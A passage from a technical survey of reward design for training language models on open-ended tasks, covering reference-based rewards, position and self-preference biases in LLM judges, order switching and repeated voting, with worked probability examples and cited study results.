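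Jiang and colleagues propose rewarding an answer only for matching the important words in the reference. A language model lists the points that an answer should make and picks keywords for each from the reference. These keywords make up about 15% of the reference's text. For each point, a program finds the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in the reference and the answer, then divides the length of that series by the number of keyword occurrences in whichever text has more.

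Suppose the keywords for one point in the landlord letter are "deposit", "inspection" and "refund", in that order. A letter that uses each once in that order scores 3/3, while one that repeats the series three times scores only 3/9. Lowering the score for repetition matters because, when the reward was simply the share of keywords present, the policy wrote very long answers to cover as many keywords as possible. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 17.8 with that simpler reward and 31.1 with the full method, which also checks properties such as length and formatting. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 39.8 with the full method.

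A small model can also learn what kind of similarity matters. In *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Liang, Li and colleagues trained PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter model, on answers rated from 1 to 5. PrefBERT takes the reference and the new answer and returns a score between 0 and 1.

One prompt asked for a petition text of 66 words. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, gave 0.82 to an answer of 688 words and 0.80 to one of 58 words. PrefBERT gave them 0.45 and 0.82, which matched the human ratings of 1 and 4 much better. GPT-4 rated policies trained with PrefBERT above their starting models. It rated policies trained with BERTScore or ROUGE, which measures word overlap, below their starting models.

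A policy rewarded for overlap can also learn to write at the wrong length. Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SERL*, compared a summarization policy trained with ROUGE against one trained on its own pairwise judgments. The ROUGE policy lost 99% of the comparisons, and its summaries were about a fifth as long as the other policy's.

The experiments by Shi and colleagues compare similarity and judging more fairly, because both used the same references and training method. After distillation, training with ROUGE brought Llama-3-8B to 56.4 on AlpacaEval, and training with BERTScore brought it to 58.8. Training with the RefEval judge, which made much better use of the same references, brought it to 73.1.

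### The likelihood of the reference

The last use doesn't score the policy's answer at all. The policy reads the prompt and writes some reasoning. A program then puts the reference answer after the reasoning and computes how probable the policy considers it. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested several versions of this reward, including:

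R = log π(a* | p, z)

Here π is the policy's probability, p is the prompt, z is the reasoning and a* is the reference answer. Reasoning gets a higher reward if it makes the reference answer easier to predict.

The logarithm is essential for long answers. If a reference has 300 tokens and each has a probability of 0.5, the whole reference has a probability of about 10^−90. Better reasoning might raise each token's probability to 0.55 and the whole reference's to about 10^−78. Both probabilities are practically zero, but their natural logarithms, about −208 and −179, are clearly different. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so it doesn't magnify the tiny differences between raw probabilities.

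Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters on mathematical proofs and on general instructions with long answers. The log-probability reward worked only as well as ordinary training to imitate the references, and the raw-probability reward mostly failed to teach the models anything. The models' written reasoning also nearly disappeared. Llama's reasoning before a proof shrank from 474 tokens to 9, so the training had become little more than imitation.

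They measured how well the models predicted the references, which doesn't show how good the models' own answers were. They also mention an earlier experiment in which a related reward did eventually surpass imitation, after about ten times as much training.

Likelihood is also sensitive to wording, so *RLPR* (2025), another paper on this kind of reward, averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. Suppose three tokens each have a probability of 0.9, and replacing one with an unexpected synonym lowers its probability to 0.01. The geometric mean, which comes from multiplying, falls from 0.9 to 0.20, while the ordinary average falls only to 0.60. *RLPR* reports that the average also tracks answer quality better. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, however, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 36.7 with this reward, barely more than the 36.3 from imitation.

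### Does a reference penalize good answers that differ from it?

The main objection to using a reference is that it may penalize good answers that take a different approach. Suppose the reference letter politely reminds the landlord of a long and friendly tenancy, while the policy writes a firm letter that cites the lease. The firm letter may be better, but it shares few words with the reference, so BLEU gives it a low score. A likelihood reward does not score the firm letter at all, and RefMatch would score a dull, polite letter higher.

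A judge that treats the reference as an opponent or an anchor is much less exposed to this problem, because it can prefer the firm letter. RefEval falls in between. Its judge picks the better answer, but the method also discourages content that goes beyond the reference, so a letter could lose because of a useful extra paragraph.

Factual questions show the problem clearly because researchers can look up whether an unusual answer is correct. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that a judge relying only on reference answers wrongly accepted 5 of 624 short answers and wrongly rejected 66. In a separate sample, they estimated that about 30% of the answers a dataset had marked wrong for not matching its references were correct, while only about 4% of those it had marked right were wrong.

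A match is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. Feng and colleagues built a grader that accepts matches and checks other answers against facts retrieved from Wikipedia. This works for questions about a date or a name, but an encyclopedia can't show whether the firm letter is better than the polite one.

If every letter in a group is firm and gets the same penalty, GRPO cancels the penalty out. The penalty does harm when one mediocre letter happens to be polite, because that letter then gets a higher advantage than better letters. Training then makes politeness more likely whether or not it improves the letter.

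On open-ended tasks, the measured harm from using references has been small. On the creative part of the benchmark WildBench, the model that Chang and colleagues trained with BLEU scored 66.7, compared with 67.2 for the one trained with a reward model. Jiang and colleagues measured how much their models' answers overlapped across five attempts at each prompt. The overlap was 24.0 with their keyword reward and 23.9 with a reward model, so the references don't seem to have made the answers more uniform.

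Both results are reassuring, but they are averages, so a reward could still have scored a few excellent answers too low. A more direct test would have people choose excellent answers that differ from the reference and check how each reward scores them.

Adding more references might help by covering more approaches, but the gains so far are modest. Jiang and colleagues' average rose from 30.7 with one reference to 31.1 with three. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, judges that voted across five references were right 82.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% with one. Covering different approaches may rarely matter on these benchmarks, or the language models that wrote the references may have taken similar approaches.

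### What does a poor reference do to the judge?

A judge may follow a bad reference or ignore it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) replaced the correct reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference. If the reference named the wrong goalkeeper, for example, an answer naming the same person should have passed.

When the reference was replaced with a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the level of guessing. The newer GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The drop nearly vanished when the wrong reference matched the judge's own answer, so the judges had understood the task and had trouble only when the reference contradicted what they had learned.

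Either behavior can harm training. A judge that follows a mistaken reference passes the mistake on to the policy. A judge that trusts its own knowledge avoids this, but it may overrule a correct reference when that knowledge is wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports a related problem in judges that answered the question themselves and used the result as the reference. They became less accurate when their own answer was wrong, because they penalized answers that may have been correct.

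For open-ended tasks, a reference is more likely to be mediocre than wrong, and mediocre references seem to do little harm to a judge's accuracy. Shi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's references with ones from Tulu-2-7B, a much weaker model. Llama-3.1-70B was then right 83.4% of the time, about the same as with no references (83.2%) and slightly less than with GPT-4o's (85.6%). The weak references helped the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, raising its accuracy from 71.0% to 73.1%.

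BLEU can't discount a bad reference in this way. When Chang and colleagues used references from a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters, BLEU matched people's choices 60.9% of the time, which is worse than always choosing the longer answer.

The effect on training is less clear. When Shi and colleagues used references from GPT-4o-mini instead of DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-8B's final AlpacaEval score fell from 73.1 to 44.4, while its Arena-Hard score hardly changed (58.7 to 58.3). But the model was also trained to imitate the references during distillation, and its AlpacaEval score after that stage was already 28.7 with the GPT-4o-mini references, compared with 53.9 with DeepSeek-V3's. Most of the drop therefore probably came from imitating weaker answers rather than from judging with them.

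## What does switching the order of the answers correct?

A judge that compares a rollout with a reference answer may tend to favour one because of where it appears in the prompt, which has nothing to do with quality. This position bias can change the verdict. The usual remedy is position switching, in which the judge compares the same two answers twice, the second time in reverse order.

### Measuring position bias

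One way researchers measure a judge's position bias is to count how often it picks the first answer when the better answer comes first as often as second. Showing every pair in both orders guarantees this balance. If the judge has to pick a winner, an unbiased one picks the first answer 50% of the time, and the distance from 50% measures the size of the bias.

The other measure is consistency, the share of pairs whose verdict survives a switch. The remaining share is the flip rate.

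A judge can favor neither position overall and still change its verdict often when the order is switched. Suppose it compares 100 pairs in both orders and changes its verdict on 40 of them. If it picks the answer shown first both times on 20 of those pairs and the answer shown second both times on the other 20, the answer shown first wins exactly half of all comparisons, so the judge's lean is zero even though the order decided its verdict on 40% of the pairs.

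A verdict can also flip because of randomness in the judge's output. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested for this with four small open judges that always picked the most probable next token. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, while switching the order changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge, so the order caused those flips.

### From GPT-4 to the judges of 2026

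*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare answers by ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, an open model, to 80 questions. Although the prompt included an instruction not to let the order affect the verdict, GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts in the two orders on 46.3% of the questions, and ChatGPT did so on 82.5%. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 tended to prefer the first answer, as did most of the judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which measured how consistent verdicts were when the order was switched.

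Newer judges lean less on average. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them on MT-Bench and measured how far the share of wins for one position was from one half:

| Judge | Distance from one half |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
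| Qwen3 8B | 0.192 |

The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so these models might do better in normal use.

A judge that leans only slightly toward one position on one task may lean more on another. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), judges compared versions of chatbot answers with labelled advertising. Switching the order changed about 21% of GPT-5.4's verdicts, 27% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 30% of Claude Opus 4.6's, although Opus hardly leaned on MT-Bench. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest lean of 0.041 in the tests by Norman and colleagues. But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders once.

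Small judges are often much less consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

The layout of the prompt can change which position a judge favours. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. When the judges had to pick a winner, switching the order of the summaries changed their choice in 24 to 53% of pairs. With the article placed before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in 52% of pairs and whichever came second in 1%. With the article placed after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout,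 the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A developer who moves the user's request from the top of a judge prompt to the bottom might therefore reverse the bias without noticing.

### Three ways to use two verdicts

Suppose a judge scores two travel plans. When plan A comes first, it gets 8 and plan B gets 7, but when B comes first, A gets 6.5 and B still gets 7.

A developer can add the scores from the two orders, as Zhang and colleagues do in *ArenaRL*. Plan A then wins by 14.5 to 14. This rule takes the size of each lead into account, so a clear preference in one order can outweigh a slight one in the other. ByteDance's Pairwise-RL similarly averages the probability of winning over both orders.

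The developer can also keep only pairs that the judge decides the same way in both orders, and discard this one. This works for preparing training data, where losing some examples is acceptable, and MiniMax's "position-switched consistent judgment" may work this way.

Finally, the developer can count every disagreement as a tie. The two plans would then each earn 0 with M1's rewards. If the judge only names a winner, adding the two verdicts has the same effect, because a win and a loss cancel out.

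#### What the second verdict is worth

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan et al., 2026) adds a term for answer order to the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that an answer wins is still P = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), but x is now the judge's true preference for the answer, plus the first-place bias if the answer comes first, or minus the bias if it comes second. With a true preference of 0.5 for the better answer and a first-place bias of 0.4, the better answer wins 71% of the time when it comes first (x = 0.9) and 52.5% when it comes second (x = 0.1). If the judge compares the answers in both orders and the two verdicts are independent, both favour the better answer in 0.711 × 0.525, or 37%, of cases, and both favour the worse one in 0.289 × 0.475, or 14%. The verdicts disagree in the remaining 49%.

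The same calculation with no bias and with a bias of 2 gives:

| First-place bias | Better answer wins when first | Better answer wins when second | Both verdicts right | Both wrong | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 39% | 14% | 47% |
| 0.4 | 71% | 52.5% | 37% | 14% | 49% |
| 2 | 92% | 18% | 17% | 6% | 77% |

Even an unbiased judge gives inconsistent verdicts on 47% of such pairs, because the answers are close and its verdicts are partly random. Most of the disagreements seen with a bias of 0.4 would occur without the bias. A noisy judge's flip rate greatly overstates its position bias unless the researcher also repeats comparisons in the same order, as Shaik and colleagues did.

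When the two verdicts agree, they are right about 73% of the time in all three rows. The judge's bias does not affect this figure, which is a strong argument for keeping only consistent pairs. A biased judge does leave fewer of them, 23% in the last row compared with 53% in the first.

Calling disagreements ties has a different benefit. With a bias of 0.4, it cuts the variance of the reward roughly in half compared with a single verdict with the answers in random order. The better answer's average reward is the same under both methods, 0.37 − 0.14, or about 0.24.

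However, switching the order doesn't recover the difference in quality that a strong position bias hides. With a bias of 2, the better answer's average reward falls to about 0.11, because position determines the outcome of most comparisons. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise warns that averaging over orders averages a model's preferences without correcting them.

Cai and colleagues therefore estimate the bias and remove it. Winning rates of 71% and 52.5% correspond to x values of 0.9 and 0.1. Half their sum is the true preference, 0.5, and half their difference is the bias, 0.4. One verdict in each order isn't enough to estimate these rates, but a developer can estimate a judge's bias from many pairs. In tests on human preferences, estimates that accounted for order stayed stable when almost all comparisons used the same order, while estimates that ignored it got much worse. The method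 assumes that a judge's bias is the same for every pair. The results on different tasks and layouts make this doubtful beyond a single kind of prompt.

### Switching in the training of judge and policy

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the starting examples for Jia and colleagues' Writing-Zero judge, showed position bias. It gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time, although the human-preferred text came first in exactly half the prompts. Jia and colleagues kept only the pairs for which Claude's verdicts in both orders matched the human label, which cut 1,000 pairs to 500. This filter also removed pairs that Claude got wrong in both orders, so the loss of half the pairs doesn't measure its position bias.

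The new judge favoured the second text even after imitating the filtered, balanced examples. Reinforcement learning on pairs in both orders then gradually raised the rate at which it chose the first text to about 50%, but the rate still swung from batch to batch.

The advantage of each correct verdict was weighted to steady the judge. When the chosen text came first, the weight was the number of verdicts in the batch that favoured the second text, divided by half the batch size. When the chosen text came second, the weight was the number that favoured the first text, divided by the same amount. If 60 of 100 verdicts favour the first text, correct verdicts for a first text get a weight of 40/50 = 0.8, and correct verdicts for a second text get 60/50 = 1.2. The judge then learns more from the correct verdicts that go against its current lean.

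The weighting visibly reduced the swings, but the average had moved to 50% without it. Jia and colleagues don't report whether the weighting made the judge more accurate.

#### Dropping inconsistent pairs from the policy's training

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) switches the order of the answers while training the policy itself, which plays characters in conversation. The method divides the rollouts for a prompt into random pairs, and a judge compares each pair in both orders. A rollout that wins both times gets a positive reward, and its opponent gets a negative one. If the verdicts disagree, the method counts the pair as a tie and leaves both rollouts out of the update, so a prompt whose pairs all tie does not contribute to that step.

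Leaving a tie out is different from giving it a reward of 0. In the group of retirement speeches where seven lost to the reference and one drew, the draw had an advantage of 2.65. If it was a draw only because the judge's verdicts in the two orders conflicted, training would strongly reinforce a speech that the judge never clearly preferred to anything. Cao and colleagues' rule would leave that speech out. The other seven would then have equal rewards, so the policy would learn nothing from the group, which seems better.

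The random pairing also keeps the number of judgments low. Eight rollouts form four pairs and need eight judgments, as many as scoring each rollout once. But each rollout is compared with only one other, so the second-best of eight gets a negative reward if it is paired with the best.

Cao and colleagues report that their method produces better role-play and more varied answers than GRPO in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Besides switching the order of the answers, the method rewards variety and favours shorter winning answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much the switching contributed.

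### What switching costs

Switching doubles the number of judgments, so M1's method would need 16 instead of 8 for a group of eight rollouts. *JudgeLM* (2023) objected that judging twice and declaring ties takes twice as long and leaves the judge as biased as before. It instead switched the order in the judge's training data to teach the judge to ignore position. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), some later methods also reward the judge during training for giving the same verdict in both orders.

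For the same number of judgments, switching the order of the answers seems to work better than repeating one order. When Wang and colleagues collected six judgments per pair, GPT-4 agreed with people on 62.5% of questions with three judgments in each order, and on 60.9% with all six in one order. For ChatGPT, the figures were 58.7% and 55.6%. But there were only 80 questions, so these gaps amount to one question for GPT-4 and two or three for ChatGPT.

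*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested the tie rule on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, where it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 percentage points. A tie counted as correct when people had also called one, so some of the gain may come from the judge declaring more ties.

A developer could save judgments by switching the order only for pairs whose verdict is likely to flip. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict flips from a judge's internal activations just before its first verdict. Given one pair that flips and one that doesn't, the classifier rated the flipping pair as riskier 62 to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. They didn't test how many judgments this would save.

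Keeping the order fixed may be enough for M1's kind of comparison. If the policy's answer always comes first and the reference second, every rollout gets the same help from the bias, and subtracting the group's average removes much of it. Choosing the order at random for each rollout would be worse, because some rollouts would win only because they came first. But a fixed order doesn't help much if the bias is strong. With a bias of 2, a rollout slightly better than the reference wins 92% of the time and a slightly worse one 82%, compared with 62% and 38% without the bias, so most groups would contain few losses to learn from.

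#### Losing the close pairs

Consistency filters mostly remove comparisons between answers of similar quality. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 often contradicted itself when the two answers' scores differed by at most one point, and rarely when they differed by three or more. Its conflict rate fell from 46.3% to 5.0% when Vicuna was compared with the much weaker Alpaca-13B. A filter could therefore discard most of a group late in training, if the answers in it have become similar in quality.

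Zarei and colleagues found that the summaries in flipped pairs were only negligibly more similar in wording and structure than those in stable pairs, so a developer can't find the pairs that flip by comparing the texts. However, the summaries within every pair were quite similar, which made a difference harder to detect.

Discarding pairs whose verdict flips when the answers are switched matters less when the judge is supplying rewards than when the pairs are training data for the judge. Shaik and colleagues found that the judge's first verdict was right on 47 to 51% of flipped pairs, no better than chance, compared with 60 to 69% of stable pairs. Discarding such a verdict while training the policy therefore loses almost nothing. But if a person has already labelled the pair, the label may still be informative, and filtering removes the examples the judge could learn the most from.

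Letting the judge declare a tie can increase disagreement between the two orders. When Zarei and colleagues added "Equal" as an option, outright reversals became rarer in seven of eight settings, but total disagreement rose in six. This was largely because judges often chose a winner in one order and "Equal" in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1's disagreement rose from 53% to 70% in one layout, even though it almost never chose "Equal".

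The option to call the summaries equal worked better when the judge compared them on one criterion at a time and first wrote an analysis of each. Together, the option and the analysis cut disagreement by 44 to 65%. But the judges then named the same winner in both orders in only 9 to 29% of comparisons, and called most of the rest equal both times. Such a judge is consistent, but if it were used as a reward, most comparisons between rollouts would end in a draw.

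### Biases that travel with the answer

Switching works because position is the only thing that changes between the two comparisons. Length and formatting stay the same, so if the judge favours long answers or ones full of headings and bullet points, both verdicts contain the same error.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, express this by adding a trait to the Bradley-Terry model. For a comparison in which answer a comes first:

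x = θ_a − θ_b + c(t_a − t_b) + κ

θ is an answer's quality, t is the trait, such as length, c is how much the judge favours it, and κ is the first-place bias. When b comes first, the comparison from a's point of view has −κ in place of κ, but the terms for quality and length stay the same.

Suppose one of two cover letters is worse by 0.5, but the judge gives it a bonus of 0.8 for length and so prefers it by 0.3. The judge also adds 0.4 to whichever letter comes first. If it compares the letters in both orders, both verdicts favour the worse letter in 32% of cases and the better one in 17%. When the two verdicts agree, they are therefore wrong 65% of the time, compared with 57% for a single verdict in a random order. Switching the order removes the noise from position, which leaves the preference for length with more influence on the result. A developer who trusts a consistent verdict would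 therefore be more likely to be misled than one who trusts a single verdict.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't separate length bias from quality either. The judge's choices fit a quality gap of −0.5 plus a length bonus of 0.8 exactly as well as a quality gap of 0.3 and no bonus, because only the sum affects the verdict. Xu and colleagues prove that this holds for any fixed trait and any number of comparisons. A statistical correction for length therefore depends on an assumption about how length and quality are related, and it penalizes good answers if longer answers are in fact better.

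Soumik measured how large a bias toward formatting can be by giving five judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown such as headings and lists. Even with the order balanced, the judges chose the formatted version 10 to 76 percentage points more often than the plain one. Two people who saw 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. The judges' position bias was at most 0.04, but that test used two identical answers and allowed ties, which made it easy to show no preference.

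The evidence on length is more mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, but only 57% after they made the summaries about equally long. Cao and colleagues judge every pair in both orders and still reduce the reward of long winners, so a winner twice as long as the shortest one gets half as much. Whether a policy learns to exploit a judge's preference for length is a separate question.

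To separate a trait from quality, a developer needs information that comparisons of finished answers don't contain. This can come from a small set of answers whose quality people have already established, or from the same content written in two ways, for example at two lengths, so that any difference in the verdicts must come from the presentation. Xu and colleagues show that the second design makes the bias measurable. It suits factual answers, which a writer can expand without adding substance, but not poems, because doubling a poem's length also changes its content.

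## What does repeated blind judging correct?

Judging the same pair several times reduces the part of a judge's error that changes from one attempt to the next. MiniMax calls its method "multiple-blind consistent judgment". "Blind" could mean that the judge doesn't see the other verdicts on the pair, which prevents copying, or that it doesn't know who wrote the answers, which prevents favouritism.

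### Hiding the other verdicts

Suppose three people compare two obituaries, and each sees what the previous person chose. If the second and third defer to the first, the result looks unanimous but reflects only one person's opinion.

Language models can also follow a stated opinion. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) added a sentence to the judge's prompt claiming that 90% of people preferred one of the answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge gave consistent verdicts in 86.6% of cases when it answered directly and 91.8% when it reasoned first. But an irrelevant sentence about one assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter lowered consistency almost as much, to 89.2% and 93.8%, so only 2 or 3 percentage points of the inconsistency seem to come from the majority's supposed opinion. The rest is probably due to distraction and ordinary randomness.

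Separate calls to a language model share no memory, so each judgment is blind to earlier verdicts unless a developer puts them in the prompt, for example to let several judges discuss a pair.

Blind verdicts aren't necessarily independent, though. Three judges that never see one another's verdicts may all be taken in by the same flowery opening.

### Hiding the author

A judge that knows who wrote an answer may favour a famous source or its own work. The second tendency, called self-preference, is hard to measure because a judge that writes good answers may be right to rate them highly.

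Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided prose so that no judge could recognize its own style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. Every model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten scored their own selections higher on average than the others', Kimi K2.6 by 1.09 points. But nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, which left an average self-preference of 0.003 points.

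They next told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely:

| Real author | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Labeling a text as the judge's own raised its average score by about 0.4 points, while the real author made no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under this label. This is strong evidence that a label alone can bias a judge, and labels are easy to remove.

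Removing names doesn't hide a model's writing style, however. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on ordinary written answers to 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10, and Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer from such a pair, compared with a baseline that left its own answers out. Several of the most capable judges clearly favoured their own answers, so more capable judges aren't necessarily fairer. Having the judges compare one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

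The two findings are compatible, because judges may like prose that resembles their own even if they have no preference for their own choice of story elements. Some of the bias Yang and colleagues measured could also reflect real differences in quality. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the team's classification of pairs as equal or unequal only 79.8% of the time. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work that traces almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' trouble with hard questions.

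Self-preference does limited harm in reinforcement learning. If the judge comes from the same model as the policy, it may favour every rollout over the reference by a similar amount, and subtracting the group's average removes much of that bias. The risk is greater when a judge chooses a reference from answers by several companies' models, because a preference for its own style could decide which answer wins.

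Calling one text "a high-quality reference answer" in the prompt also breaks the blindness, even though it doesn't name an author. The labels that Chae and colleagues used didn't name one either. When the reference is one of the answers being compared, neutral names such as "answer A" and "answer B" are safer.

### What votes would do if they were independent

Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two answers, and each verdict is independent of the others. For an open-ended task, "better" here means the answer most readers would prefer. A majority of three votes is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

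P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a judge is right 60% of the time and its votes are independent, the majority of three votes is right with probability 0.216 (all three correct) + 0.432 (exactly two correct) = 0.648. Five votes raise this to 0.683 and eleven to 0.753. The improvement is slow because the judge is only slightly better than a coin toss.

A developer can get the result of three votes with fewer than three judgments. If the first two agree, the third can't change the majority, so the judge only needs to vote again when they disagree. With p = 0.6, this takes 2.48 judgments on average.

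For training data, a developer may prefer a unanimity filter, which keeps a pair only if all k votes agree. The share of the remaining labels that are right is:

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each of three independent votes has a probability p = 0.7 of being right, all three are right for 34.3% of pairs and all three are wrong for 2.7%. A filter that keeps only pairs with unanimous votes therefore keeps 37% of them, and 93% of their labels are right, compared with 70% for a single vote.

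Both calculations assume that the judge has the same chance of being right on every pair. In practice, some pairs are easy and others mislead the judge. The table compares two judges that are both right 60% of the time on average:

| Votes | Right 60% of the time on every pair | Right 90% of the time on half the pairs, 30% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 57.7% |
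| 11 | 75.3% | 53.9% |

The second judge becomes less accurate with more votes. A majority vote converges on the verdict the judge gives most often for each pair, whether or not that verdict is right. Voting therefore removes the judge's occasional mistakes on the easy pairs, but also its occasional correct verdicts on the misleading ones.

### Repeating one judge

Jia and colleagues found that eight votes raised their Writing-Zero judge's accuracy from 57.5% to 59.2% on cultural and creative writing and from 54.8% to 57.6% on everyday writing. If the votes had been independent, with even splits decided at random, accuracy would have risen to about 66.0% and 60.4%. Voting therefore achieved about a fifth of that gain on the first test set and half on the second, though chance may have affected these shares because the sets contain only about 1,000 and 800 pairs.

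Judging twice improved the policy even less. In one training run, the judge compared each rollout with its reference twice, and the rollout earned 1 if it won both times and −1 otherwise. Before training, the model scored 6.89 on WritingBench and 1.23 on Jia and colleagues' own test. Training with single verdicts brought these scores to 8.29 and 3.84, and training with two verdicts brought them to 8.35 and 3.86.

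Jia and colleagues leave open whether a split verdict should earn −1 or 0. Suppose one rollout has a 70% chance of winning each vote and another has a 30% chance:

| Rule | Average reward, better rollout | Average reward, worse rollout | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.84 |
| Two votes, a split earns −1 | −0.02 | −0.82 | 0.66 |
| Two votes, a split earns 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.42 |

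The two rollouts are 0.8 apart under every rule, so the best rule is the least noisy one, which gives a reward of 0 for a split. The rule Jia and colleagues used has another drawback because their method uses the reward directly as the advantage, without subtracting the group's average. Even the better rollout then has a slightly negative advantage on average, so training would make it a little less likely.

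Liu and colleagues gained more from repeated judging with DeepSeek's judge. They shuffle the answers before each judgment, have the judge write new principles each time, and add up the scores. Eight judgments raised the average over their benchmarks from 67.9 to 70.6, and 32 raised it to 71.0. A judge built from the same model with compatible training data, but without DeepSeek's training method, gained only 0.6 points from eight judgments, so the method seems to have made repeated judgments more useful.

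But the 67.9 comes from a single judgment with some randomness in the choice of words. When the same judge always picked the most probable next word, a single judgment scored 69.9, only 0.7 points below the score for eight judgments.

Choosing among the judgments worked better than counting all of them. Liu and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a judgment was correct, and added up the scores from only the half it rated highest. This raised the average to 72.0 with eight judgments and 72.8 with 32. Keeping only the single best of 32 gave 71.5, so the other judgments in the top half also helped. The second model is trained on pairs with known preferences, so part of the improvement comes from additional labelled data rather than repetition.

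Developers can also spend the extra compute on a longer judgment. Jayarao and colleagues compared the two options with their 4-billion-parameter judge on RewardBench:

| Method | Compute | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct verdict | 1 | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| Several direct verdicts, combined | 3 | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| One verdict after reasoning | 1.5 to 2.5 | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

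A single verdict given after reasoning was at least as accurate as repeated judging in every category, and it cost less. Repetition makes sense only once the developer has made the single judgment as good as they can.

#### A settled opinion can be wrong

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same question. The order of the answers changed at random, so part of this disagreement is position bias. On average, 11 votes were enough to match the 50-vote majority 95% of the time. For the 15 questions on which verdicts varied most, many of them about writing, code and reasoning, 15 votes matched it only 90% of the time.

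The 50-vote majority is the verdict the judge settles on, and more votes can't correct it if it's wrong. The two models' majority verdicts matched on only 22 of the 29 questions. When Yagubyan reworded the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. A developer running eleven judgments might therefore do better to vary the wording than to repeat one prompt, although Yagubyan didn't test this.

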